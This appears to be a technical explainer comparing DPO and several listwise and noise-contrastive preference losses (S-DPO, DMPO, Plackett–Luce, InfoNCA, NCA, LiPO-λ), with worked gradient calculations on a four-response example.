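# Multiple Negatives per Prompt in Noise-Contrastive and Listwise Preference Losses

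## How preference training works and what counts as a negative

In preference training, a language model learns from judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. The best-known method for learning directly from such judgments, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses two responses at a time, one better and one worse. But many datasets have four or eight responses per prompt, and another family of losses scores all of them together. Some of these losses derive from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that fits a model by training it to tell real data from noise. The extra worse responses take more computing time, and their benefit is not obvious.

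### Probabilities and gradient steps

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text that comes back. The model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. A product of several hundred numbers below 1 is absurdly small, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens:

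log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Here π stands for the model. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. Adding 1 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Before preference training, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of good responses to a set of prompts. The loss is the same as in the original training on raw text, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Nothing in this stage marks a response as bad. Developers then freeze one copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model and start preference training from the other copy.

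Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the developer wants. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the parameters, and each step moves every parameter a little way against its derivative. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take far too long, so each step uses a noisy estimate from a mini-batch, a small random sample of prompts. Mini-batches at this stage are small. For example, Lambert gives 256 prompts for the open model OLMo 2. Larger batches give less noisy gradients and so allow larger steps. Much of the interest in multiple negatives comes from the hope that scoring more responses per prompt will also reduce the noise, without any new prompts.

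### From a reward to the DPO loss

Suppose that some function r(x, y) gave every response a reward for quality. One could then train the model to produce high-reward responses. In practice the reward is itself a model fitted to limited data, and it is accurate only for text resembling those data, so the developer also charges the language model for moving away from the reference model. The aim is to maximise

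average reward − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses drawn from the model π, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and α sets the price of disagreement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add another reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

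This problem has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines. Define a new distribution

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) over every possible response, and serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = α log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + α log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves α log Z(x) − α · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_opt. The optimal model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/α) and then normalised.

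Unfortunately nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the rearranged equation backwards: if a reward determines an ideal model, then a model also determines a reward, up to the term α log Z(x). They define the implicit reward of a response as

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

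with β playing the part of α. It measures how much more likely the response has become since preference training began. At the start the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is 0. (Some later work keeps α and β as two separate settings.)

The last ingredient is a model of the judge. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, takes the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 to be exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Now substitute the expression for the reward:

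r₁ − r₂ = [implicit reward of 1 + β log Z(x)] − [implicit reward of 2 + β log Z(x)]

Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same number in both brackets and drops out. The DPO loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the judge's actual verdict:

−log σ(implicit reward of the better response − implicit reward of the worse one)

Training requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling. The derivation assumes that judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is at best an approximation.

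Without Z(x), the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this is harmless in theory, because two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same ideal model. The probabilities of all possible responses must still add up to 1, which ought to fix the level of the rewards, but the loss involves only two of those responses. Probability can therefore move from both of them to the rest, so a good response can become less likely while the loss improves.

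The push on a response is the derivative of the loss with respect to that response's implicit reward. DPO pushes the better response up and the worse one down with equal weight, σ(implicit reward of worse − implicit reward of better). This weight starts at 0.5, shrinks towards 0 as the model separates the pair correctly, and grows towards 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. Even with equal pushes, the two implicit rewards may move by different amounts, because the same parameters produce both responses and a step that lowers one response's reward may also lower the other's.

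Lambert, in a revision dated 29 November 2026, ranks DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but reports that developers still use DPO and its relatives widely because they are simple. Lambert also judges that the choice among these losses matters far less than the starting model and the data, which is probably worth remembering when two losses differ by only a point or two on a benchmark.

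### Where several responses to one prompt come from

The oldest source is people. To train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The team used these comparisons to fit a separate reward model. When it shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response appeared in several comparisons and comparisons from the same prompt are strongly correlated. This correlation also means that 36 comparisons from one prompt carry much less information than 36 from different prompts. Keeping a prompt's comparisons together in one batch element prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, because each response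 then needed one pass through the network instead of one per comparison.

Ratings by a stronger model are cheaper to collect, and K responses need only K ratings, whereas comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 judgments. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard dataset of this kind, built from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 down to the much weaker Pythia-12B, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5 on each of four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same data for training but describes a single rating per response, from 0 to 10. Cui and colleagues count 340,025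 usable pairs. Six pairs for every prompt would make 383,802, so presumably many responses were tied.

A developer can also sample responses from the model about to be trained and score them with a reward model. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) drew eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model of 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. Lists save work here because the responses share one prompt, which a human judge reads only once and a machine can process once for all the samples.

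These sources supply different kinds of worse response. Liu and colleagues' negatives are responses the model would actually write. Many of UltraFeedback's negatives come from unrelated models, some of them poor. Lambert describes a more extreme recipe used for two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. The better responses come from a model with 32 billion parameters, and the worse ones come from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

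### What a single pair leaves out

Suppose a judge has rated four responses to one prompt out of 10, with A getting 9, B 7, C 6 and D 2. A is the chosen response, the one marked as best in the data. A negative is any other response to the same prompt that the loss contrasts with the chosen one. K is the number of responses the loss scores together, including the chosen one, so using all four gives K = 4 and three negatives.

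"Negative" describes a response's role in the comparison, not its quality, so B, with a 7, may be a good answer. Likewise, Lambert points out that the chosen response only has to beat the alternatives, and all the responses, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

The table follows the example from the start of training to midway through, using invented but plausible implicit rewards. The last column gives the DPO weight each response would have had if the developer had paired it with A.

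| Response | Rating | Implicit reward at the start | Implicit reward midway | DPO weight against A, midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 9 | 0 | 1 | – |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0.018 |

At the start, every pair has weight 0.5, so the developer's choice of negative doesn't affect the size of the push. Midway through training, the pair A–B still has weight 0.378, about 21 times that of A–D, which the model has almost finished learning. B is now a hard negative, meaning that the current model gives it an implicit reward or likelihood close to or above that of the chosen response. Hardness in this sense depends on the model as well as the text, and it changes during training.

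The usual way of preparing UltraFeedback for DPO keeps one pair per prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the method, which also produced the data for the chat model Zephyr-7B-β. It takes the top-scored response as chosen, picks one of the other three at random as rejected, and drops the remaining two. This leaves 61,100 training pairs and discards roughly 122,000 responses that GPT-4 had already scored. In the example, A is paired with B, C or D with equal probability, and the other five of the six possible comparisons are lost. Because the random choice is made when the dataset is built, more passes over the data never bring them back.

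Reducing the list to a pair also discards the ratings. Responses rated 9 and 7 are then recorded the same way as responses rated 9 and 2, as one win and one loss. Keeping the whole list only as a ranking loses the same information, because a ranking doesn't record how far apart the responses are. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three others whose labels range only from 0.51 to 0.49. A loss based on order alone treats both lists identically.

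So a method that uses all four responses with their ratings differs from DPO on a single pair in at least two ways. It uses more negatives, and it uses information about how bad each one is. If it does better, we can't tell from that result alone which of the two was responsible.

### Gradient noise, speed and the chosen response's probability

To measure whether more negatives make the gradient less noisy, one can hold the model's parameters fixed, draw many mini-batches with the same number of prompts, compute the gradient for each, and average the squared distances of these gradients from their mean. Some of this noise comes from sampling the prompts and some from sampling a negative for each pair. Midway through the example, the push on A is 0.378, 0.269 or 0.018 depending on which negative is drawn, with an average of 0.222. Using all three negatives removes the noise from sampling negatives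 but not the noise from sampling prompts. The noise should also be compared with the size of the mean gradient, because halving every gradient cuts the variance to a quarter without making the loss any better.

Training speed can be measured per gradient step or per unit of compute. The first measure is the number of steps a model needs to reach a fixed standard on held-out prompts, such as a given win rate against a baseline. The second also accounts for the compute each step uses. The trained model must process every response it scores, so with responses of similar length, a step at K = 4 uses about twice as much compute as a step on pairs. The reference model's log-probabilities add little compute because a developer can calculate them once and store them. A method with K = 4 that needs half as many steps therefore uses about the same total compute. A fair comparison for four responses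 on each of 1,000 prompts is two responses on each of 2,000, if the extra prompts exist. If they do not, and the extra responses are already in the dataset, the case for using those responses is much stronger.

The quantity to record for the chosen response is its log-probability under the trained model, averaged over prompts and tracked through training, because the gap between chosen and negative responses does not show whether that log-probability has risen or fallen. With β = 0.1, A's implicit reward of 1 midway through training means that its log-probability is 10 higher than under the reference model, so A is about 22,000 times as likely. Subtracting 5 from all four implicit rewards gives −4, −4.5, −5 and −8. The differences between them, and so the DPO loss on any pair, stay the same, but A's log-probability is now 40 lower than under the reference model.

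## The losses that score several responses, worked on one example

Every loss in this section starts from the same K implicit rewards, computed by running the trained model and the reference model on each of the K responses to a prompt. In the running example, the four responses rated 9, 7, 6 and 2 have implicit rewards s_A, s_B, s_C and s_D. All four rewards are 0 at the start of training, and midway they are 1, 0.5, 0 and −3. The losses differ in how they combine these rewards, sometimes together with the ratings, into a single number to minimize. This step takes very little compute compared with running the model, so all the losses need about the same compute at the same K.

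We compare the losses by their push on each of the four responses. A plus sign below means the loss raises the response's implicit reward, and a minus sign means the loss lowers it.

Most of these losses are relative, meaning they depend only on the differences between the implicit rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all four rewards doesn't change a relative loss, so its four pushes must sum to zero. An absolute loss also depends on the level of each reward, so its pushes don't have to sum to zero.

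### More pairs from the same list

The simplest way to use all four responses is to keep the DPO loss and feed it more pairs. Chen, He and colleagues tried two versions. The first pairs the best response with each of the others:

−log σ(s_A − s_B) − log σ(s_A − s_C) − log σ(s_A − s_D)

The second adds the pairs B–C, B–D and C–D, for six terms in all. Liu and colleagues use the same all-pairs sum and call it the pairwise logistic loss.

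In the first version, A gets three upward pushes at once, which total 1.5 at the start and 0.664 midway. B, C and D each get the same downward push as they would in a pair of their own. Midway, those pushes are 0.378, 0.269 and 0.018, respectively.

With the other three pairs added, B starts with a net upward push of 0.5, because it loses to A but beats C and D. Midway, the pair A–B lowers B by 0.378, B–C raises it by the same amount and B–D raises it by 0.029, so the net push is only 0.029 upward. C now takes most of the downward push, 0.599. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. If the model only has to write answers like A, ranking B, C and D is wasted effort. But B is a decent answer and D is a bad one, and the first version starts by pushing both down equally.

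### One winner among K

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It describes a judge who picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(reward). The ranking A, B, C, D then has probability

[e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))] × [e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))] × [e^(r_C) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))]

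With only two responses this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

Often the losing responses have not been ranked against each other. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) trains language models to recommend films, books and music. The prompt lists a user's past choices, the chosen response is the title of the item the user picked next, and the negatives are randomly sampled titles of other items. Since these negatives have no order, the loss needs only the probability that A comes first, regardless of how the rest are ordered.

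Six rankings of four responses begin with A. All six share the first factor above. The other two factors together give the probability of one particular order of B, C and D, and those three must come in some order, so over the six rankings these probabilities sum to 1. Only the first factor survives. Replacing the rewards with implicit rewards (the term with Z(x) cancels, as it did for DPO) and taking the negative logarithm gives the top-one softmax loss:

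−log( e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C) + e^(s_D)) )

The fraction is A's softmax share. Chen, Tan and colleagues call the method S-DPO and write the loss as −log σ(−log Σ exp(s_j − s_A)), with the sum over the negatives j. This is the same quantity in a form closer to DPO. With a single negative, the inner logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving the DPO loss. The loss has since appeared outside recommendation in *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, which derives it in the same way.

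The four softmax shares are p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D. The upward push on A is 1 − p_A, and the downward push on each negative is its own share. At the start every share is 0.25, so the push is 0.75 upward on A and 0.25 downward on each negative. Midway, the exponentials are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.050, which sum to 5.417. The upward push on A is then 0.498, and the downward pushes on B, C and D are 0.304, 0.185 and 0.009.

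Chen, Tan and colleagues split the downward push on each negative into two factors. The first is the total weight on the prompt, 1 − p_A, which is 0.498 midway. The second is that negative's share among the negatives, e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_j), which is 0.611 for B, 0.371 for C and 0.018 for D. B doesn't have to be labeled as a hard negative, because its larger share comes from the current implicit rewards. They call this an inherent benefit of mining hard negatives and credit it with making S-DPO more effective and stable than DPO.

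The algebra is right, but ordinary DPO does much the same thing when it gets all three pairs. Its downward pushes midway (0.378, 0.269 and 0.018) follow nearly the same pattern. Once A is far ahead of every negative, the two losses become practically identical, since both push each negative down by about e^(s_j − s_A). They differ when A is behind. DPO then pushes hard on every negative that is ahead of A, while the softmax concentrates on the highest-scoring one. Suppose the implicit rewards are 0 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and −3 for D. DPO on best-against-each pushes B down by 0.998 and C by 0.953, both close to the maximum DPO weight of 1. The softmax pushes B down by 0.950 and C by only 0.047.

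Chen, Tan and colleagues describe hard negatives as the items the model is more likely to recommend, but a negative's weight depends on its implicit reward, which measures how far the response's probability has moved since training began. At the start all the weights are equal, even if the reference model is a thousand times more likely to write B than D. The weights match the paper's description of "hard" only if the reference model gives all the candidates the same probability, which a model fresh from supervised fine-tuning does not do.

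The setting of β matters too. The running example uses β = 0.1, so midway the four log-probabilities have changed by +10, +5, 0 and −30. With β = 0.01, the same changes give implicit rewards of only 0.1, 0.05, 0 and −0.3. The softmax then pushes B down by 0.270, C by 0.257 and D by 0.190, with little extra weight on the hard negatives. With β = 1, A's share is already 0.993, so the loss on this prompt is close to zero. Researchers use settings this far apart. S-DPO's main experiments use β = 1, Liu and colleagues use 0.05, and Chen, He and colleagues use 0.01 by default.

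### Averaging the negatives

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, also work on recommendation, and their loss looks like a small variation on S-DPO. They call the method direct multi-preference optimisation, or DMPO. It averages the negatives' implicit rewards and puts the average into a single DPO term:

−log σ( s_A − (s_B + s_C + s_D)/3 )

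They argue that averaging over several negatives makes the model learn about all of them more evenly. They base the formula on an analogy with older pairwise ranking losses, not on a model of how someone chooses from a list.

The push on A is σ(average negative reward − s_A), and each negative is pushed down by a third of that. At the start, A is pushed up by 0.5 and each of the others down by 0.167, the same as with the average of the three DPO losses. Midway, the two losses give different pushes. The negatives' average reward is −0.833, mostly because of D, so A is 1.833 ahead of that average. The push on A therefore falls to just 0.138, and the push on each negative to 0.046, even though B is only 0.5 behind A.

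Removing D from the list raises DMPO's push on A from 0.138 to 0.321 and its push on B from 0.046 to 0.160. Including D, which the model has already learned to avoid, therefore reduces the push on B, which it hasn't, by 71%. D barely affects the top-one softmax loss, whose push on B is 0.307 without D and 0.304 with it. If D's reward fell further, to −10, DMPO's push on A would drop to 0.015, while the softmax's would stay at about 0.49.

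D will probably fall further, since DMPO keeps pushing it down as hard as B. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. They divided the negatives in a DMPO run into those clearly less likely than the chosen response and those about as likely or more so. The second group, the hard negatives, made up 6.3% of the total early in training and 7.6% late, even though the loss fell throughout. They explain that easy negatives make up most of an average over many negatives, and therefore most of the gradient. That is true, but it leaves out the shared weight in front of the average, which has a larger effect in the running example. Adding D cuts that weight by 57%, whereas dividing it among three negatives instead of two reduces each one's share by only a third.

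A falling DMPO loss is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because the loss can get very low with one of the pairs still in the wrong order. DMPO applies −log σ to the average gap, and since −log σ is convex, the result can never exceed the average of the three separate DPO losses. Midway, the DMPO loss is 0.148 and the average DPO loss is 0.269.

### The full ranking

When the data do contain a complete ranking, there is no need to sum over the orders of the losers. The Plackett–Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the whole three-factor product above, with implicit rewards in place of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in an appendix to the DPO paper. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, describe it as K − 1 successive choices, which is the easiest way to work out the pushes. Each choice is a top-one softmax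 loss on a shrinking list, and the pushes add up. At the start of training:

| Choice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from A, B, C, D | +0.750 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| B from B, C, D | – | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| C from C, D | – | – | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| Total | +0.750 | +0.417 | −0.083 | −1.083 |

D loses every contest, while A appears in only one, so the loss at first pushes hardest on the worst response. The imbalance grows with the length of the list, because the last of K responses is pushed down by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. With eight responses, that is 1.718, against an upward push of 0.875 on the best. If the worst response comes from a much weaker model, as some of UltraFeedback's do, the trained model would probably never have written it anyway.

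The effect fades as D's reward falls. Midway, the pushes are 0.498 up on A, 0.085 up on B, 0.508 down on C and 0.075 down on D. C now gets the largest downward push because its reward is only 0.5 below B's in the second contest. With the same implicit rewards, this loss pushes B up, while the top-one softmax loss pushes it down.

This makes the Plackett–Luce loss depend on the lower ranks being right, and a judge may have little basis for putting a 7 above a 6. Wu and colleagues address this by mixing two losses, one for the recorded ranking and one for the ranking that is least plausible under the current model. They prove that the least plausible ranking lists the responses from the lowest implicit reward to the highest, so finding it doesn't require a search through all K! rankings.

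Chen, He and colleagues object that DPO on many pairs, unlike their own losses, has no guarantee of converging to the ideal model. But if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that A ranks above B is σ(r_A − r_B), whatever else is on the list. When one of the two comes first overall, A is the winner with that same probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both sums of DPO losses therefore reach their minimum at the correct reward differences, as do the top-one softmax and Plackett–Luce losses. Increasing K doesn't move any of these minima, so under these assumptions extra negatives can help only by letting the model reach the minimum with less noise or in fewer steps.

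### Ratings as targets: InfoNCE and InfoNCA

The losses so far have used only the order of the responses. InfoNCA and the related loss NCA also use the ratings. They come from a different line of research, which began with fitting models whose probabilities do not add up to 1.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed drawing noise from a known distribution and training a logistic classifier, built from the model's log-density, to tell the real data from the noise. To classify well, the classifier must estimate the ratio of the data's density to the noise's density correctly at every point, including its overall scale. Training can therefore estimate the model's normalising constant as another parameter, without having to compute it separately.

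InfoNCE turns this into a multiple-choice question. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) give the model N samples, one real and N − 1 noise, and train it to pick out the real one with a softmax. They show that, for any number of noise samples, the optimal score is proportional to the ratio of the real sample's density to the noise density. Doubling every score leaves the softmax shares unchanged, so InfoNCE doesn't determine the scores' overall scale, whereas the original yes-or-no version does.

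Chen, He and colleagues apply both ideas to preference training. The noise comes from the reference model, and the "real data" are imaginary samples from the ideal model, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x).

For InfoNCA, imagine that one of the four responses came from the ideal model and the other three from the reference model, and that someone shuffled them. If A is the odd one out, the probability of seeing this set is

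π_opt(A) · π_ref(B) · π_ref(C) · π_ref(D) = [π_opt(A)/π_ref(A)] × [π_ref(A) · π_ref(B) · π_ref(C) · π_ref(D)]

The second bracket is the same whichever response is the odd one out, so it cancels from the comparison. The ratio in the first bracket is exp(r_A/α)/Z(x), and Z(x) cancels as well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A came from the ideal model is

q_A = e^(r_A/α) / (e^(r_A/α) + e^(r_B/α) + e^(r_C/α) + e^(r_D/α))

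and similarly for the others. These are the target shares. The model's own answer to the same question is its softmax shares p, and the InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

−(q_A log p_A + q_B log p_B + q_C log p_C + q_D log p_D)

The push on each response is q − p, the target share minus the current share. With α = 1, ratings of 9, 7, 6 and 2 give targets of 0.843, 0.114, 0.042 and 0.001, so at the start InfoNCA pushes A up by 0.593 and pushes B, C and D down by 0.136, 0.208 and 0.249. Unlike the top-one softmax loss, it pushes a response rated 7 down less than one rated 2 from the first step. At α = 3.33, the largest value Chen, He and colleagues tried, B's target is 0.264, which is above its starting share of 0.25, so B moves up slightly.

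InfoNCA's four pushes all vanish once the gaps between implicit rewards equal the gaps between ratings divided by α. With α = 1, A's implicit reward should end up 2 above B's and 7 above D's. The top-one softmax loss has no such stopping point, so it keeps widening the gaps indefinitely, though more and more slowly.

The connection with DPO takes two steps. First let α shrink towards 0. The target for the best response is then 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−gap/α) over the others), where each gap is the best rating minus the other response's rating. Every term in the sum goes to 0, so the target goes to 1 and all the other targets go to 0. Only the term −log p_A survives, which is the top-one softmax loss. Now set K = 2:

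−log( e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) ) = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))) ) = −log σ(s_A − s_B)

This is the DPO loss. With K = 2 and a larger α, InfoNCA is DPO with soft labels. At α = 1, ratings of 9 and 7 give the first response a label of 0.88 and the second a label of 0.12.

In practice the limit matters more than the general case, because Chen, He and colleagues use α = 0.01 by default. On a ten-point scale, dividing the two-point gap between A and B by α gives 200, so B's target is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Even with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the target would be about 2 in a billion. At its default setting, InfoNCA is therefore almost identical to the top-one softmax loss, except where the best ratings tie or nearly tie. This helps separate the effect of more negatives from the effect of the ratings, because the ratings explain very little of any difference in performance between InfoNCA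 at α = 0.01 and DPO on a single pair.

The theory behind InfoNCA fits practice loosely in other ways too. The derivation takes the noise responses from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of other models. The loss estimates Z(x) by averaging exp(r/α) over the K responses, and when α is small, the best response accounts for nearly all of that average. Chen, He and colleagues argue that a larger K helps by improving this estimate. Finally, the theoretical optimum is out of reach, because with α and β both at 0.01, A's log-probability would have to rise by 20,000 relative to B's before the pushes vanished.

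When several responses tie for best, InfoNCA with a tiny α splits the target equally among them. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, derived the same loss, up to a constant factor, from the Plackett–Luce model. Their recommendation data contain several items that a user liked, in no particular order. The exact Plackett–Luce probability that all k liked items beat all the others requires a sum over the k! orders of the liked items, which quickly becomes impractical as k grows. Their loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, and the bound gets tighter as the negatives' total weight grows. With one liked item, their loss reduces to S-DPO.

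Liu and colleagues also test a softmax loss, which they say corresponds to the method of Chen, He and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues compute each target by dividing the label by the sum of the labels, without an exponential. Labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 give targets of 0.375, 0.292, 0.25 and 0.083. Midway through the running example, A's share is already 0.502, so this loss would push A down by 0.127 and push D, the worst response, up by 0.074. We can therefore infer little about one of these losses from results for the other.

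### An absolute loss: NCA

NCA goes back to the original yes-or-no question. Draw a single response, with equal odds, from either the ideal model or the reference model. The probability that it came from the ideal model is π_opt/(π_opt + π_ref). Putting the trained model in place of the ideal one turns this into σ(log(π/π_ref)), and with β = 1 the logarithm is just the response's implicit reward. The loss, summed over the K responses, is

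−Σ [ q_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−s_i) ]

with the same target shares q as in InfoNCA. No response appears in another's term, except through the targets. The first part raises a response's implicit reward in proportion to its target, the second part lowers every response's reward, and the net push is q_i · σ(−s_i) − σ(s_i)/K.

When all the target weight is on A, as with a small α, NCA starts by pushing A up by 0.375 and each of the others down by 0.125. Midway, it pushes A up by 0.086, B down by 0.156, C down by 0.125 and D down by 0.012. These pushes sum to −0.206, whereas those from a relative loss always sum to zero. The push on A is already small because NCA, unlike the top-one softmax loss, aims at a particular level for A's reward.

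Subtracting 5 from every implicit reward makes the contrast clearer. The relative losses give the same pushes as before, but NCA now pushes A up by 0.978 and barely moves the other three. Chen, He and colleagues designed NCA to do this because they attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability under DPO and InfoNCA to those losses not depending on the overall level of the rewards.

With two responses and α near 0, the NCA loss becomes −log σ(s_A) − ½ log σ(−s_A) − ½ log σ(−s_B), which is still an absolute loss and so does not reduce to DPO. NCA's theoretical guarantee strictly covers only β = 1, but the experiments again default to β = 0.01.

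### Weighting pairs by rating and rank

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues favour, comes from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order web pages. The prompt plays the part of the search query and the responses play the part of the pages. To bring in the rest of the list and the distances between labels, Liu and colleagues put a weight on each pair in the all-pairs DPO loss:

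Σ Δ_ij · [−log σ(s_i − s_j)], over all pairs in which i has the higher label

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|

The gain G is 2^label − 1, so it depends on the quality of the response. The discount D is log(1 + rank), where the rank is the response's current position in the list sorted by the model's implicit rewards. Search engineers score a ranking by adding up G/D over the list, which rewards putting good pages near the top. The weight Δ_ij is the change in that score when i and j swap places.

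Dividing the ratings by ten gives labels between 0 and 1. Logarithms are to base 2 (another base only rescales everything). The gains are 0.866, 0.625, 0.516 and 0.149. Midway, the model ranks the four responses correctly, so the values of 1/D are 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. The pair A–D gets a weight of 0.408, A–C gets 0.175, A–B gets 0.089 and B–C gets 0.014. Multiplying by the DPO weights, which are small for pairs the model has already separated, gives total pushes of 0.088 up on A, 0.025 down on B, 0.051 down on C and 0.011 down on D.

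So C gets about twice as much pressure as B, even though B is the harder negative. This is because B is nearly as good as A, so confusing the two does little harm. Of the losses here that sum DPO terms over pairs, only LiPO-λ accounts for both how close a rival is and how much worse it is.

On the first step, every implicit reward is 0, so the ranks depend on how the code breaks ties. C gets a downward push of 0.082 if ties are broken in order of rating, but an upward push of 0.026 if they are broken in the opposite order. Tie-breaking stops mattering as soon as the rewards start to differ.

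### The pushes side by side

The two tables show the results. The DPO losses are summed over pairs, not averaged. InfoNCA uses α = 1, NCA puts all the target weight on A, and LiPO-λ breaks the initial tie in order of rating.

At the start, with all implicit rewards at 0:

| Loss | A (9) | B (7) | C (6) | D (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, A against each | +1.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| DPO, all pairs | +1.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 | −1.500 |
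| Top-one softmax (S-DPO) | +0.750 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| DMPO | +0.500 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.750 | +0.417 | −0.083 | −1.083 |
| InfoNCA | +0.593 | −0.136 | −0.208 | −0.249 |
| NCA | +0.375 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| LiPO-λ | +0.336 | +0.010 | −0.082 | −0.265 |

Midway, with implicit rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −3:

| Loss | A (9) | B (7) | C (6) | D (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
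| DPO, A against each | +0.664 | −0.378 | −0.269 | −0.018 |
| DPO, all pairs | +0.664 | +0.029 | −0.599 | −0.095 |
| Top-one softmax (S-DPO) | +0.498 | −0.304 | −0.185 | −0.009 |
| DMPO | +0.138 | −0.046 | −0.046 | −0.046 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.498 | +0.085 | −0.508 | −0.075 |
| InfoNCA | +0.341 | −0.190 | −0.143 | −0.008 |
| NCA | +0.086 | −0.156 | −0.125 | −0.012 |
| LiPO-λ | +0.088 | −0.025 | −0.051 | −0.011 |

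The losses that single out a winner push B down throughout, while the two that use the whole order but not the ratings, Plackett–Luce and all-pairs DPO, push it up. By midway, every loss except DMPO has little further effect on D.

The losses also differ in scale. At the start, the push on A is more than four times as large under DPO on best-against-each as under LiPO-λ, so with plain gradient descent the same learning rate would give very different step sizes. The usual optimisers reduce this difference. Chen, He and colleagues train on UltraFeedback with AdamW at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying a whole loss by three changes very little.

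But the factor by which these losses differ changes during training. From the start to midway, the push on A falls to 66% of its original size under the top-one softmax loss, 44% under DPO on best-against-each, 28% under DMPO and 23% under NCA. When a mini-batch mixes prompts at different stages, DMPO therefore gives a half-learned prompt about a quarter of the weight of a fresh one, while the softmax gives it two thirds. AdamW cannot undo this because it receives only the batch's combined gradient. A learning rate that suits one loss may be too high or too low for another, so an experiment that uses the same rate for all of them partly compares step sizes.

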